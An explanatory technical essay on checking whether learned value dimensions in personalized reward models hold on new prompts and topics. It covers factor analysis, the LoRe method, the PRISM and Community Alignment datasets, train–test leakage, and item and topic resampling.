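# Testing whether learned value dimensions hold on new items and new topics

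## What a learned value basis is and why its items matter

Developers usually adjust large language models to human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses to a prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the problem with two users, one who prefers a formal answer and one who prefers a casual answer. The shared reward is about equal for the two answers and suits neither user.

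Some methods therefore record who gave each judgement and look for structure in the disagreements. They produce a learned value basis, which is a small set of dimensions (axes) shared by everyone. Each person is described by their weights on these dimensions. One axis might run from blunt to gentle and another from religious to secular, though the fitting process doesn't name them. A few weights may be enough to predict how a person would judge a response they have never seen. But the dimensions may depend on the questions as well as the people, so asking the same people different questions might have produced different dimensions.

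### From a table of judgements to a few axes

In this table, the rows are raters, the people who judge, and the columns are items, the things they judge. Four imaginary raters score three chatbot responses from 1 to 7. The brackets show each score minus its column's average.

| Rater | Blunt criticism of an essay | Gentle comment on the same essay | Consolation that appeals to faith |
|---|---|---|---|
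| Ana | 7 (+2) | 4 (−1) | 6 (+2) |
| Ben | 7 (+2) | 4 (−1) | 2 (−2) |
| Chloe | 3 (−2) | 6 (+1) | 6 (+2) |
| Dev | 3 (−2) | 6 (+1) | 2 (−2) |
| *Average* | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The averages describe what the raters share, which is a slightly lower opinion of the consolation than of the comments on the essay. The bracketed numbers show how the raters differ. Subtracting the averages loses nothing if the aim is to study people. Ward points out in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* that, for tables of this kind, differences between column means do not affect estimates of how much people vary. The remainders still combine a rater's reaction to the particular item, noise, and any general generosity (a rater who marks everything high keeps a positive remainder in every column). General generosity drops out when raters compare two responses instead of scoring them one at a time.

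Now take only the first two columns. A single axis reproduces all eight bracketed numbers. Give Ana and Ben a weight of +1 and Chloe and Dev a weight of −1, give the blunt criticism a loading of 2 and the gentle comment a loading of −1, and multiply. The third column does not fit this pattern, because Ana and Ben part ways on it. It needs a second axis, with Ana and Chloe at +1 and Ben and Dev at −1. In general, if dᵢⱼ is the disagreement of rater i on item j, the summary has the form

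dᵢⱼ ≈ wᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + wᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … + wᵢₖbₖⱼ

where the w's are the rater's weights, the b's are the item's loadings, and K, the number of axes, is small. This is the core of factor analysis, which psychologists have long used to reduce batteries of test questions to a few traits. With 1,000 raters, 500 items and three axes, 4,500 numbers stand in for half a million cells. (The axes can be rotated without changing the fit, so the data settle the space that the axes span and not each axis separately.)

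### The same idea as a reward model

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. It starts from a table P of users by items and factors it as P = WR, where W contains the users' weights and R is the reward basis. The cells of P hold rewards, which nobody observes directly; a rater only reveals which of two items has the higher reward. The table also can't have a column for every possible item, because an item is now a prompt together with a response, and the number of possible texts is the size of the model's vocabulary, at least 32,000 tokens, raised to the power of the text's length. *LoRe* therefore replaces R with a function that computes an item's loadings from its text.

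In the notation of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the reward that rater u attaches to response y to prompt x is

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · wᵤ

The embedding e(x, y) is a list of d numbers that an existing model uses to represent the prompt and response. Fitting does not change that model, and d is 4,096 in the experiments of Eldagla and colleagues. V is a matrix with d rows and K columns, one column for each axis, and wᵤ is the list of the rater's K weights. Multiplying the embedding by V gives the item's loadings. Multiplying each loading by the rater's weight for that axis and adding the results gives the reward. For example, if there are two axes and a response has loadings of 1.5 and −0.5, its reward is 2.5 for a rater with weights 2 and 1, and −2 for a rater with weights −1 and 1.

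To get from rewards to choices, both groups use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write y⁺ for one response, y⁻ for the other, and Δ for the difference between their embeddings, e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻). Then

probability that u prefers y⁺ to y⁻ = σ(rᵤ(x, y⁺) − rᵤ(x, y⁻)) = σ(Δ · V · wᵤ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), in which e is the ordinary mathematical constant and not the embedding. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The fitting procedure looks for the V and the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, usually with some penalty to keep the numbers from growing too large.

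LoRe requires a rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, whereas Eldagla and colleagues allow both positive and negative weights. Two raters with exactly opposite tastes can share one axis if weights can be negative, but they need two axes in LoRe, so "five dimensions" may not mean the same thing in different papers.

Eldagla and colleagues also split each rater's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation, wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ. The product V · w̄ is the population direction, the direction of preference that the raters share. It serves the same purpose as the column averages in the table. Those averages don't work in many datasets because two raters rarely judge the same item, and a column with one entry has no useful average to subtract.

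Factor analysis estimates an item's loadings from people's ratings of that item, so it can't produce loadings for an item nobody rated. A reward basis can produce loadings for any text, including texts on topics that were absent from the data, but we can't tell from the formula whether those loadings are any good.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues fit their model to two public datasets that keep each rater's judgements separate. For one of them, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English-speaking crowdworkers in late 2023. Each rater filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave, then held up to about six conversations with models, writing their own prompts. Two conversations could be about anything, two were about something important to the rater or expressive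 of their values, and two were about something that people in their community or country would disagree about. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the rater placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. In later turns, the rater scored pairs of answers from the model they had scored highest at the start.

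*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Alignment dataset, collected through a data-labelling company in two waves in 2025 in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters picked the best of four responses and explained why for 44% of the choices. They started conversations with prompts the researchers supplied, and later with their own. After the first turn of any conversation, the rater always wrote the prompt. A language model drafted 1,146 English prompts for the supplied set, and professional translators translated them into the other languages.

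| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, living in five countries |
| Comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues count them | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Non-English comparisons | 1% | 66% |

The Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 annotators. Eldagla and colleagues describe it as a study with 15,000 participants, but that figure comes from a separate survey in the Community Alignment paper, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries.

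In PRISM, each prompt has a single rater (a nested design), while the supplied prompts in Community Alignment each have many (a crossed design). Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM raters' identities were somewhat related to the topics they raised, so part of an apparent difference between two raters may come from what they chose to talk about.

### Why the items matter

In the imaginary table, Ana and Ben are indistinguishable until the item about faith, because the first two columns contain no contrast on which they differ. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the data enter only through the differences Δ. Suppose that no pair of responses differs along some direction v in the embedding space, so that Δ · v = 0 for every pair. Then adding any multiple of v to a rater's direction V · wᵤ does not change the probability of any recorded choice. The data are therefore compatible with complete indifference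 to v, even if the rater cares strongly about it. Worse, a penalty on large numbers will set that component to zero, so raters will appear to agree in the fitted model.

Zhang and colleagues give the plausible example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that drafts the candidate responses hardly ever produces the religious reply, raters never choose between the two, and collecting more data won't show that their preferences differ.

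Evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that such gaps are common. They looked at two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. People in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions when they chose among chatbot responses, but the responses from the 21 models tested did not. In 60–80% of cases, four responses sampled from a model included none on the traditional side, or none on the survival side.

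To test how this affects learning, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and replaced the human choices with those of an AI judge that always favoured one chosen value. They then varied only the candidate responses, trained Llama models on the judge's choices, and measured how often the trained model beat the original on that value. For traditional values, training the smaller Llama with direct preference optimisation, a standard method, gave a win rate of 49% when the candidates came from one model and 56% when they were PRISM's own, which came from 21 models. The win rate was 81% when a single model was instructed to write four responses representing diverse values. PRISM's responses did allow some learning, with a best win rate of 65% across all values and methods. The experiment also measured a trained model's behaviour, not axes recovered from people. But because the prompts and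 the judge's preference stayed fixed, it is hard to attribute the gap to anything except the candidate responses.

Adding similar items can also enlarge an axis. In the imaginary table, the squared disagreements add up to 20 for the two essay items and 16 for the faith item, so bluntness is the leading axis. If a second faith item split the raters in the same way, faith would lead by 32 to 20. An analyst who ranked these four people's values by axis size would then reverse the ranking, even though none of the four had changed their mind.

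A similar effect appeared with real people in the YouGov survey. Each set of responses included a default answer from a Llama model and three that the researchers had picked to span a value dimension. Zhang and colleagues left choices of the default out of their main analysis, and people's scores centred roughly on "balanced". Including those choices moved the scores towards self-expression. The default answers mostly leaned that way, which gave many sets two responses on that side and one on the other.

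The choice of topics has the same effect. The instructions for drafting Community Alignment's supplied prompts excluded politics, physical and mental health, misinformation and civil rights, among other subjects. A basis fitted only to those prompts is unlikely to show a political axis, however divided the raters are, though some may have raised politics in their own prompts. Psychologists know this problem from ability tests. *the new psychometrics*, an online summary of a textbook's advice on factor analysis, notes that the standard tests would miss abilities such as a jockey's rapport with horses and a mason's skill at splitting a brick with one blow.

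### Other people and other items

The statistical side of this is old. Kaiser and Caffrey (1965), in *Alpha Factor Analysis*, distinguished statistical inference from psychometric inference. Johnston (1970), in *Empirical Statistical Sampling Distributions of Some Indices of the Number of Factors*, spells out the difference. Statistical inference runs from the people in a study to other people who might have answered the same questions. Psychometric inference runs from the questions in the study to other questions that might have been put to the same people. Any real factor analysis contains both kinds of error. Purely statistical tests for the number of factors, Johnston explains, take the items as the complete set and the people as a sample, while purely psychometric tests do the reverse, so each deals with one kind of error by assuming the other away. (She also reviews some composite tests,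 such as Cattell's scree test, which make no explicit assumption about either.)

Ordinary error bars usually treat raters as a sample and items as fixed. They shrink as raters are added, and can become very small even when the axes are specific to the items used. Recruiting more people does not fix this and can even mislead. Johnston notes, from work by Browne in 1969, that when the items are only a sample, statistical tests tend to report more factors as the error from sampling people falls, up to one fewer than the number of items.

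Ward's formula for the simplest case, in which each person has one underlying score, shows which quantity does help. If σ²ₚ is the variance between persons, σ²ᵣ the leftover variance on a single item, and n the number of items, then the reliability of a person's average, taken as a measure of how they would score across all items of that kind, is

σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ᵣ/n)

When σ²ᵣ is three times σ²ₚ, two items give a reliability of 0.40, eight give 0.73 and twenty give 0.87. The formula does not include the number of raters, so adding raters would improve the estimates of the two variances but would not make an average over two items more reliable. The formula also assumes that the items are a random draw from the relevant universe. The 1,146 prompts meet this assumption loosely at best, because they came from a language model with a list of forbidden subjects.

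Two checks directly test whether the learned dimensions depend on the particular items or topics used to fit them. In item resampling, researchers refit the basis on different subsets of the items and check whether the same dimensions appear. In held-out-topic transfer, they fit the basis on some topics and test whether it predicts how raters disagree on others.

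## Choosing what to hold out and how to split the data

Both checks start by splitting the items into a fitting set and a held-out set, and the split limits what a good score can mean. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) treats dependence between training and test data as an error unless the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. In one of its examples, a histopathology study on predicting gene mutations made a claim about new patients, but the same patients supplied both training and test observations. That split would have been fine for a claim about new samples from the same patients. With a value basis, prompts and topics take the place of patients.

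### Five claims and the splits they need

| The basis predicts disagreement on | What must stay whole, on one side of the split | What both sides still share |
|---|---|---|
| new comparisons on the same prompts | each comparison | prompts, and often responses |
| new prompts in the same topics | each prompt with its responses, its later turns and everyone's judgements of it | topics |
| new topics | every prompt on the topic | kinds of task, method of collection |
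| new task types | every item of that type | method of collection |
| new datasets | the dataset | perhaps only the embedding model and the code |

The claims get broader down the table, except that a new task type can involve old topics. A claim that the dimensions hold on both new task types and new topics requires held-out items that are new in both respects.

A random split of comparisons supports only the claim in the top row. Suppose a PRISM rater scores responses A, B and C to one prompt, in that order of preference. The scores imply three comparisons, and a random split may put A–B and B–C in the training data and A–C in the test data. But the embedding differences satisfy

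e(A) − e(C) = [e(A) − e(B)] + [e(B) − e(C)]

so any reward direction that gets both training comparisons right also gets the test comparison right. It need not reflect anything about the rater beyond their opinion of three particular texts. In Community Alignment the overlap takes a different form. Picking the best of four responses yields three comparisons, and all three contain the winner.

The problem gets worse if other raters judged the same responses. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a trained model can then memorise which response wins for a given prompt, while an untrained baseline gains nothing, so the split exaggerates the benefit of training. They held out whole prompts in their simulated data and whole conversation turns in Community Alignment. Holding out turns is safer than holding out comparisons, but two turns of one conversation usually share a subject, so testing a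 claim about new prompts requires keeping each conversation on one side of the split.

Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on a random half of each PRISM rater's interactions, tested it on the rest, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. The repetitions show how much the score depends on the split, but not how it would change on new topics, because every split leaves the same topics on both sides. The experiment also included raters whose data wasn't used to fit the basis, which tests whether the basis works for new people but not whether it works for new questions. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make this distinction in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, where they say that holding out questions tests a different capability from holding out groups of people or later periods of data collection.

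A mismatched split inflates a score more when the data differ more across the boundary. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared random splits with splits that respected time order, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random splitting raised AUC by 0.023 on average on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and had close to zero effect on benchmarks with no real drift. The data were tabular, so these numbers don't carry over to preferences about text, but the pattern probably does. A small gap between a random split and a topic split may therefore only mean that the chosen topics were similar.

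Failure on a new dataset is the hardest result to interpret because so much changes at once. PRISM and Community Alignment, for example, differ in their rating methods, their mix of languages, and the responses themselves. PRISM's models were instructed to keep to 50 words, while the model behind Community Alignment was instructed to make most of its responses differ from one another. Eldagla and colleagues tested transfer from PRISM to Community Alignment only for the population direction, which transferred in part. Success can also mislead, because supposedly separate benchmarks sometimes draw on the same surveys, as Wu and Bodhwani warn.

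### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design all raters judge the same items, and in a nested design each rater judges their own. To see why this matters, take one comparison j and write the log-odds that rater u prefers the first response as

aⱼ + dᵤⱼ

where aⱼ is what raters share on that comparison and dᵤⱼ is this rater's disagreement. If several raters judge j, their average gives an estimate of aⱼ, and the remainders give estimates of the d's. If only one rater judges j, the data depend on the sum alone. Adding 1 to aⱼ and subtracting 1 from dᵤⱼ changes nothing that anyone could observe.

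Suppose Ana and Ben have the same tastes as everyone else. They want warm responses from a chatbot when they are grieving and short ones when they are doing their taxes. But Ana only asks about grief and Ben only asks about tax. In this nested dataset, Ana always picks the warm response and Ben the short one, and a model with personal weights can mistake this for a difference in their tastes. The population direction prevents the mistake only if a single direction in the embedding space can express "warm for grief, short for tax". The personal weights can fit whatever it can't express.

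A random split then hides the mistake. Ana's held-out conversations are also about grief, so the taste for warmth wrongly attributed to her predicts them well, and personalisation seems to help. That inferred taste would fail to predict her preferences on tax questions. Holding out topics is therefore even more important with nested data than with crossed data.

The choice of responses can also hide real differences between raters, as Eldagla and colleagues realised when they built their simulated raters. If each simulated rater had judged responses written specially for them, a single direction shared by all raters could have been enough to identify the tailored response. Personal weights would then have looked unnecessary, even though the raters were built to have different tastes. The team instead generated 20 responses to each of 60 prompts and had every simulated rater judge responses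 from the same pool of 1,200.

PRISM is nested throughout. It comes closest to a crossed design in small neighbourhoods of nearly identical prompts, which Kirk and colleagues found by searching the embedding space. One of these, around the question "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Preferences still differed within such neighbourhoods, which is good evidence that disagreement in PRISM doesn't come only from what people chose to discuss. Even this neighbourhood isn't crossed, though, because the models generated new responses for each person and the fourteen people didn't all rate the same ones.

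Community Alignment is partly crossed. On each prompt with at least ten raters, all of them judged the same responses. Ten raters are enough to estimate only roughly what raters share. If opinion is evenly divided, the share who prefer a response has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' design, conversations run for two to four turns and only the first turn can use a supplied prompt. Even in conversations that open with a supplied prompt, then, between half and three quarters of the turns are nested.

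An analyst can get a crossed subset by keeping only the opening turns with supplied prompts, but those prompts avoid politics and other contested subjects. Neither dataset therefore has many people judging the same responses on contested subjects, which would be ideal for testing value dimensions.

### Defining a topic

Researchers can label topics in advance or let an algorithm group the prompts. Labels are easy to understand and criticise, but somebody has to decide whether a question about a religious hospital refusing abortions belongs under religion, health or abortion. Clustering scales better, and the algorithm's settings determine where such questions go.

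Kirk and colleagues clustered PRISM's opening prompts. They used a pretrained language model to represent each prompt as 768 numbers, compressed these to 20, and applied HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated ones unassigned. This produced 22 topics, which GPT-4 Turbo named, and left 30% of prompts as outliers. If a topic split puts all the outliers in the training data, some may closely resemble prompts in the held-out topic. Dropping them all discards nearly a third of the prompts, and probably the more unusual ones. A reasonable compromise is to train on the outliers except those that lie near a held-out prompt.

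How finely to divide the topics depends on the claim and the data available. If the topics are very fine, similar topics end up on both sides of the split, and the test shows little more than whether the dimensions hold on new prompts. If they are very coarse, there are only a handful of held-out scores, so one odd topic can dominate the average. The number of conversations per rater also limits the choice in PRISM. If 70% of its 8,011 conversations fall into 22 topics, the average topic has about 255 conversations, so at most 17% of the 1,500 raters can have discussed it. Each of those raters has only about five other conversations from which to learn their weights. Grouping the 22 topics into six or seven broader ones would give each test more raters but remove more of each rater's training data.

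The raters who discuss a topic are not a random sample. In Kirk and colleagues' regressions, older people brought up elections and travel more often than younger people, and participants from the US asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. Holding out abortion in PRISM therefore shifts the test towards American raters, so a poor score could reflect the change of raters rather than the change of topic. Comparing the same raters' scores on their other topics helps to separate these explanations.

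*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, warns that random splitting can spread duplicates across training and test data. Splitting by topic has the same weakness when two clusters contain nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?" and "Is there a God?". Single-link clustering, which Kirk and colleagues used for their neighbourhood search, is well suited to finding such cases. It merges any two groups whose closest members are within a chosen distance, so prompts in different final groups are always farther apart than that. It can also chain together prompts that have little in common, so someone needs to read the groups. Translations need separate attention, because a model trained on the French version of a Community Alignment prompt has already seen the content of the English version in the test data.

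The remedy is to merge such topics or hold them out together. But the decision should be based on the content of the prompts, never on how people answered them. If raters divide over assisted dying the same way they divide over abortion, that is the kind of transfer the test is meant to detect. Merging the two topics because their ratings agree would prevent the test from detecting it.

Duplicates also inflate some models' scores more than others'. When Roth copied rows across the split so that 10% were duplicates, scores rose least for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, and most for decision trees, which can memorise individual rows. By the same logic, near-duplicate prompts should inflate the score of a basis with many axes more than that of a basis with one, and so distort the choice of how many axes to keep.

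### Whether PRISM's conversation types are task types

PRISM's three conversation types (unguided, values guided and controversy guided) are a poor test of transfer between task types. Raters use the same slider in all three, and only the hint about what to discuss changes. Kirk and colleagues found that 21 of their 22 topics were significantly correlated with conversation type, climate change being the exception. Unguided conversations leaned towards recipes, travel and popular culture, values-guided ones towards relationships, job searches and religion, and controversy-guided ones towards abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict. A basis that fails on controversy-guided conversations may therefore have failed because of the topics. The types don't split the topics cleanly either, because raters could raise any subject under any of them.

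The types are still useful as a rough stress test. Kirk and colleagues found that zephyr-7b ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern, so what people liked depended on the type. They also released a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each type, so that this effect isn't confused with differences in how many of each type a person completed. A real test of task types would require labeling what each prompt asks the model to do, such as give an opinion, recommend something or draft a text, and then holding out one kind of request within topics that contain several.

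### Choosing the rank and penalties inside the training topics

Before fitting a basis, researchers must choose its rank (the number of axes, K), the penalties on large weights, the learning rate and when to stop training. If they compare several settings on the held-out topic and report the best, the topic is no longer held out. Roth measured this error on 2,047 tabular datasets. Using test scores to choose among model configurations raised AUC by 0.040 on average and inflated the result in 92% of datasets. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Rescaling variables with the training and test data together, which *REFORMS* also lists as leakage, changed AUC by less than 0.005. Most of the gain from selecting the best result came from noise, which grows as the test set shrinks. A single PRISM topic is much smaller than the median dataset Roth tested, which had about 1,900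 rows.

The solution is to set aside one topic and choose the settings with an inner split of the remaining topics. This means holding out each remaining topic in turn (or in groups), fitting the basis to the rest with every candidate setting, and picking the setting with the best average score on the held-out topics. The basis is then refit on all the remaining topics with that setting and scored once on the topic set aside at the start. The inner split has to hold out whole topics too. If it holds out random comparisons, it will favour settings that capture details of the training topics, probably with too many axes and too weak a penalty to generalize to new topics.

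This takes a lot of fitting. Eldagla and colleagues tried 33 combinations of learning rate and penalties, and one fit with eight axes and 200 raters took about three minutes on an ordinary processor. At that speed, trying all 33 combinations on 22 outer topics with five inner groups each would need 3,630 fits, or about seven and a half days of computing if run one after another (and much less in parallel). Changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 0.03, whereas neighbouring penalty settings differed by about 0.001. They had to start every configuration from identical values, because otherwise the search would have favoured configurations that happened to get good starting values.

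### The fault in LoRe's released code

Even a perfect split can't keep out information that reaches the model through the items themselves. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with LoRe, they found that the preprocessing stored each chosen response as a string and each rejected response as a list. The next step converted both to text for the embedding model, which left the chosen response as normal prose but wrapped the rejected one in square brackets and quotation marks. In 151 of 12,999 turns there was no rejected response, and the code embedded the empty brackets.

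The consequences follow from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose list formatting shifts an embedding by roughly the same vector f each time. The difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings is then Δ − f, where Δ is the difference that clean text would have given. A reward direction of −f scores this as

(Δ − f) · (−f) = ‖f‖² − Δ · f

which is positive whenever the formatting shift outweighs the ordinary difference between the responses along f. One direction therefore predicts every choice by every rater. Eldagla and colleagues found that all the columns of the basis converged on it. After they formatted both sides alike and discarded the empty turns, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model.

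In Kapoor and Narayanan's classification this is an illegitimate feature, a proxy for the answer that would be unavailable in real use. They cite a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for hypertension. Testing on new patients would not have exposed that error, because their records listed the drugs too. LoRe's preprocessing marked the rejected responses in both the training data and the held-out data. The same mark would have appeared with new topics, new task types, new raters, or another dataset run through the same script. Resampling the items would not have revealed the problem either, because every random half would have yielded the same direction and the basis would have looked extremely stable.

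It is less clear how much the fault affected the published results. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM for LoRe and 62.5% for a single reward model shared by all raters. With a formatting mark as clear as the one in the released code, both accuracies should have been close to 98%. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the preprocessing, based on private correspondence with the LoRe team.

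Other checks would have caught the problem. An accuracy of 0.98 on subjective choices is suspicious, since people don't agree even with themselves that often. Reading a few of the texts exactly as the embedding model received them would have revealed the brackets. A more systematic test is to shuffle the "chosen" and "rejected" labels at random and rerun the whole procedure, which should bring accuracy down to one half. Eldagla and colleagues ran a version of this test on their corrected data and got 0.506 on PRISM and 0.498 on Community Alignment. The shuffle has to come before the preprocessing to expose this fault. The faulty code would then put brackets around whichever response was labeled "rejected", and accuracy would stay near 0.98. If the shuffle came after the embedding step, the brackets would no longer match the labels, and accuracy would fall to one half despite the fault.

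## Refitting the basis on resampled items

Researchers can test whether a basis depends on its items by repeatedly drawing sets of items from the ones they already have, fitting the basis to each set, and seeing how much it changes. An axis that appears only when a few particular items are drawn probably reflects those items more than the raters. The surest test would be to write new items and have the same people judge them, but resampling takes less work.

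The raters stay the same in every draw, whereas much of what the literature calls split-half replication keeps the items fixed and varies the respondents. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, both halves cover the same questions and language models, and differ only in which runs they include.

### The procedure

1. Choose the unit to draw. It should be the unit that stays whole in the matching data split, either a prompt with all its responses, later turns and judgements, or a whole topic.
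2. Draw a set of units at random and keep every rater's judgements of the items in it.
3. Refit everything from the raw judgements: the item averages or population direction, the penalties, the number of axes K, the axes themselves and the rater weights.
4. Store K, the axes (the matrix V in a reward basis), the rater weights, the list of units drawn and the random seed.
5. Repeat with a new draw.

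Step 3 takes the most computing, but it lets the analyst see that the number of axes depends on the items. If the analyst instead chooses K once on the full data, every refit returns K axes, whether or not the drawn items support that many.

The rater weights in step 4 matter because two random halves have no items in common. Nobody can compare loadings item by item across them, but the raters are the same people in both. (A reward basis also allows a comparison of the two V matrices, since both refer to the same embedding.)

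Some of the change between refits comes from the random starting values rather than the choice of items. The procedure therefore needs a baseline, made by refitting several times on the full set of items and changing only the starting values.

Advice on the number of repeats varies. *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the R Documentation page for a function by Christian Hennig that tests clusters in a similar way, recommends 100 but adds that fewer can still be informative. Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, expects five or ten repeats to give some insight into which features of an elaborate analysis are stable. Fewer repeats would save time, because choosing the settings afresh for each one is slow. With the same settings, inner groups and fitting speed as in the earlier estimate for held-out topics, 100 repeats run one after another would take about 34 days.

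### Bootstrap draws, halves and subsamples

Take 40 items, eight on each of five topics. Four ways of drawing from them give quite different tests.

| Scheme | What one draw contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Item bootstrap (40 draws with replacement) | about 25 distinct items, some repeated | repeats can create false axes |
| Random halves | two sets of 20 with no item in common | each axis has half as many items behind it |
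| Repeated subsamples of 80% | 32 distinct items | any two draws share about 26 items |
| Topic bootstrap (5 draws with replacement) | on average 3.4 distinct topics | only 126 different draws |

A bootstrap draw is as large as the original set, so the spread across draws is meant to show directly how uncertain the full analysis is. Subsamples contain no repeated items, but large ones overlap so much that their refits will resemble each other. *Validation of K-means Clustering* (Mucha and Bartel, 2017) cites earlier work by Mucha in which larger subsamples were worse at identifying the true number of clusters, and 90% subsamples did very badly.

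Random halves give the cleanest comparison, because shared items can't explain any agreement between the two refits. But they can make axes that rest on few items look less stable than they are. In the earlier example of Ward's formula, an average over eight items had a reliability of 0.73. Over four items it is 0.57, which is also the correlation to expect between two averages over four different items each. A sound axis that rests on eight items could therefore give rater weights that correlate at only 0.57 between halves.

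*Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) shows the same dependence on length in an item bootstrap on college students' opinions. For each scale length up to eight items, the study drew that many items with replacement from a pool of eight survey questions, 1,000 times. The correlations between the scales rose as the scales got longer. The study was measuring the reliability of a scale, where a repeated question does limited damage, but repeats are a much bigger problem when the aim is to find axes.

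### False axes from duplicated items

Drawing n items with replacement from a set of n leaves out any given item with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. Unless n is very small, this is close to 1/e, or 0.37, so a draw contains about 63% of the distinct items, and copies fill the other places. Copies of people cause little trouble, since two real people can give the same answers. But a copied item correlates perfectly with its original, and factor analysis uses correlations between items as evidence of an axis.

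Suppose the 40 items are completely unrelated, so there are no axes to find. The Kaiser–Guttman rule, an old method for choosing the number of axes, keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1. An eigenvalue measures how much variance an axis accounts for, in units of one item's variance. For unrelated items, every eigenvalue is 1 apart from sampling error, so the rule should keep no axes. If one item is duplicated, the item and its copy correlate perfectly, and their two-by-two block of the correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The rule then keeps an axis that consists of a single question counted twice. An average bootstrap draw includes 10 or 11 of the 40 items at least twice, so the rule would keep 10 or 11 axes where there are none.

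Other rules for choosing K face the same difficulty. When an item is drawn twice, a rater's reaction to that item, including any accidental click, appears in two columns and looks like something the columns have in common. Items with nearly identical wording cause a milder form of this problem in ordinary data. *Unique Variable Analysis* (Christensen, Garrido and Golino, 2023) lists inaccurate estimates of internal structure among the usual consequences when items share more than the trait they measure.

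Copied items are less of a problem for a reward basis, because it computes loadings from the text. A copied comparison therefore adds no new column and only counts twice in the fit. Copies can still bias the choice of K toward too many axes, as near-duplicate prompts do, if the inner split puts one copy in the training data and another in the validation data. Assigning items to the inner groups before drawing prevents this, because all copies of an item then stay on the same side of the split.

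Hennig's function offers three remedies for clustering methods that have trouble with repeated points. It can use each drawn point only once (the default), take random subsets of half the data, or add noise to the points after drawing. The first two work for factor analysis, but adding noise helps little because a copied item with a little noise still correlates almost perfectly with the original.

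However, dropping the copies can make clusters look more stable than they are. Mucha and Bartel drew 250 bootstrap samples from 300 random points with no cluster structure, then clustered each sample with and without its copies. The clusters looked clearly more stable without the copies for almost every number of clusters from 2 to 11. On data with three true groups, both versions picked the right number, but dropping the copies again overstated the stability of the wrong numbers. Mucha and Bartel only conjecture about the cause, and they studied only one clustering method, k-means. Their experiment is closer to a reward basis, where a copy acts as a weight on a data point, than to factor analysis, where it adds a variable. It seems sensible to keep the copies as weights in a reward basis and drop them in factor analysis. Either way, the analyst should run the same scheme on data with no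 structure. In a crossed dataset, the analyst can create such data by shuffling each item's judgements among the people who rated it.

The analyst can also give items random weights instead of copying them. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, describe a "double or nothing" version that gives each unit a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, which amounts to taking a random subset of about half the units. Weights from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 keep every item in the fit and vary only its influence. In a reward basis, the analyst multiplies each item's contribution to the fitting criterion by its weight.

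### Drawing whole topics

Splitting the 40 items into random halves hardly changes the mix of topics, and in about 98% of splits both halves contain all five topics. Suppose one topic is religion and only its eight items reveal an axis from religious to secular. A random half includes at least two of those items 98% of the time, so the axis has a chance to reappear in almost every refit. A bootstrap draw of five whole topics omits religion with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the axis can't appear in those refits. Random halves could therefore make the axis look general when it depends on a single topic. The raters' religious views would still be real, but a basis fitted to the other four topics would not capture them.

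McCullagh, in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000), worked out what happens to the simplest statistic, an average, when the data come in blocks. Let there be b blocks of n observations, with variance T between blocks and variance E within them. The true variance of the overall average is

(nT + E) / (nb)

With five topics of eight items, T = 1 and E = 3, the true variance is 0.275. Drawing individual items gives 0.093 on average, about a third of that. Drawing whole topics with their items intact gives 0.22. This second method underestimates the true variance by a fraction 1/b, where b is the number of topics, or by a fifth for five topics and 1% for a hundred.

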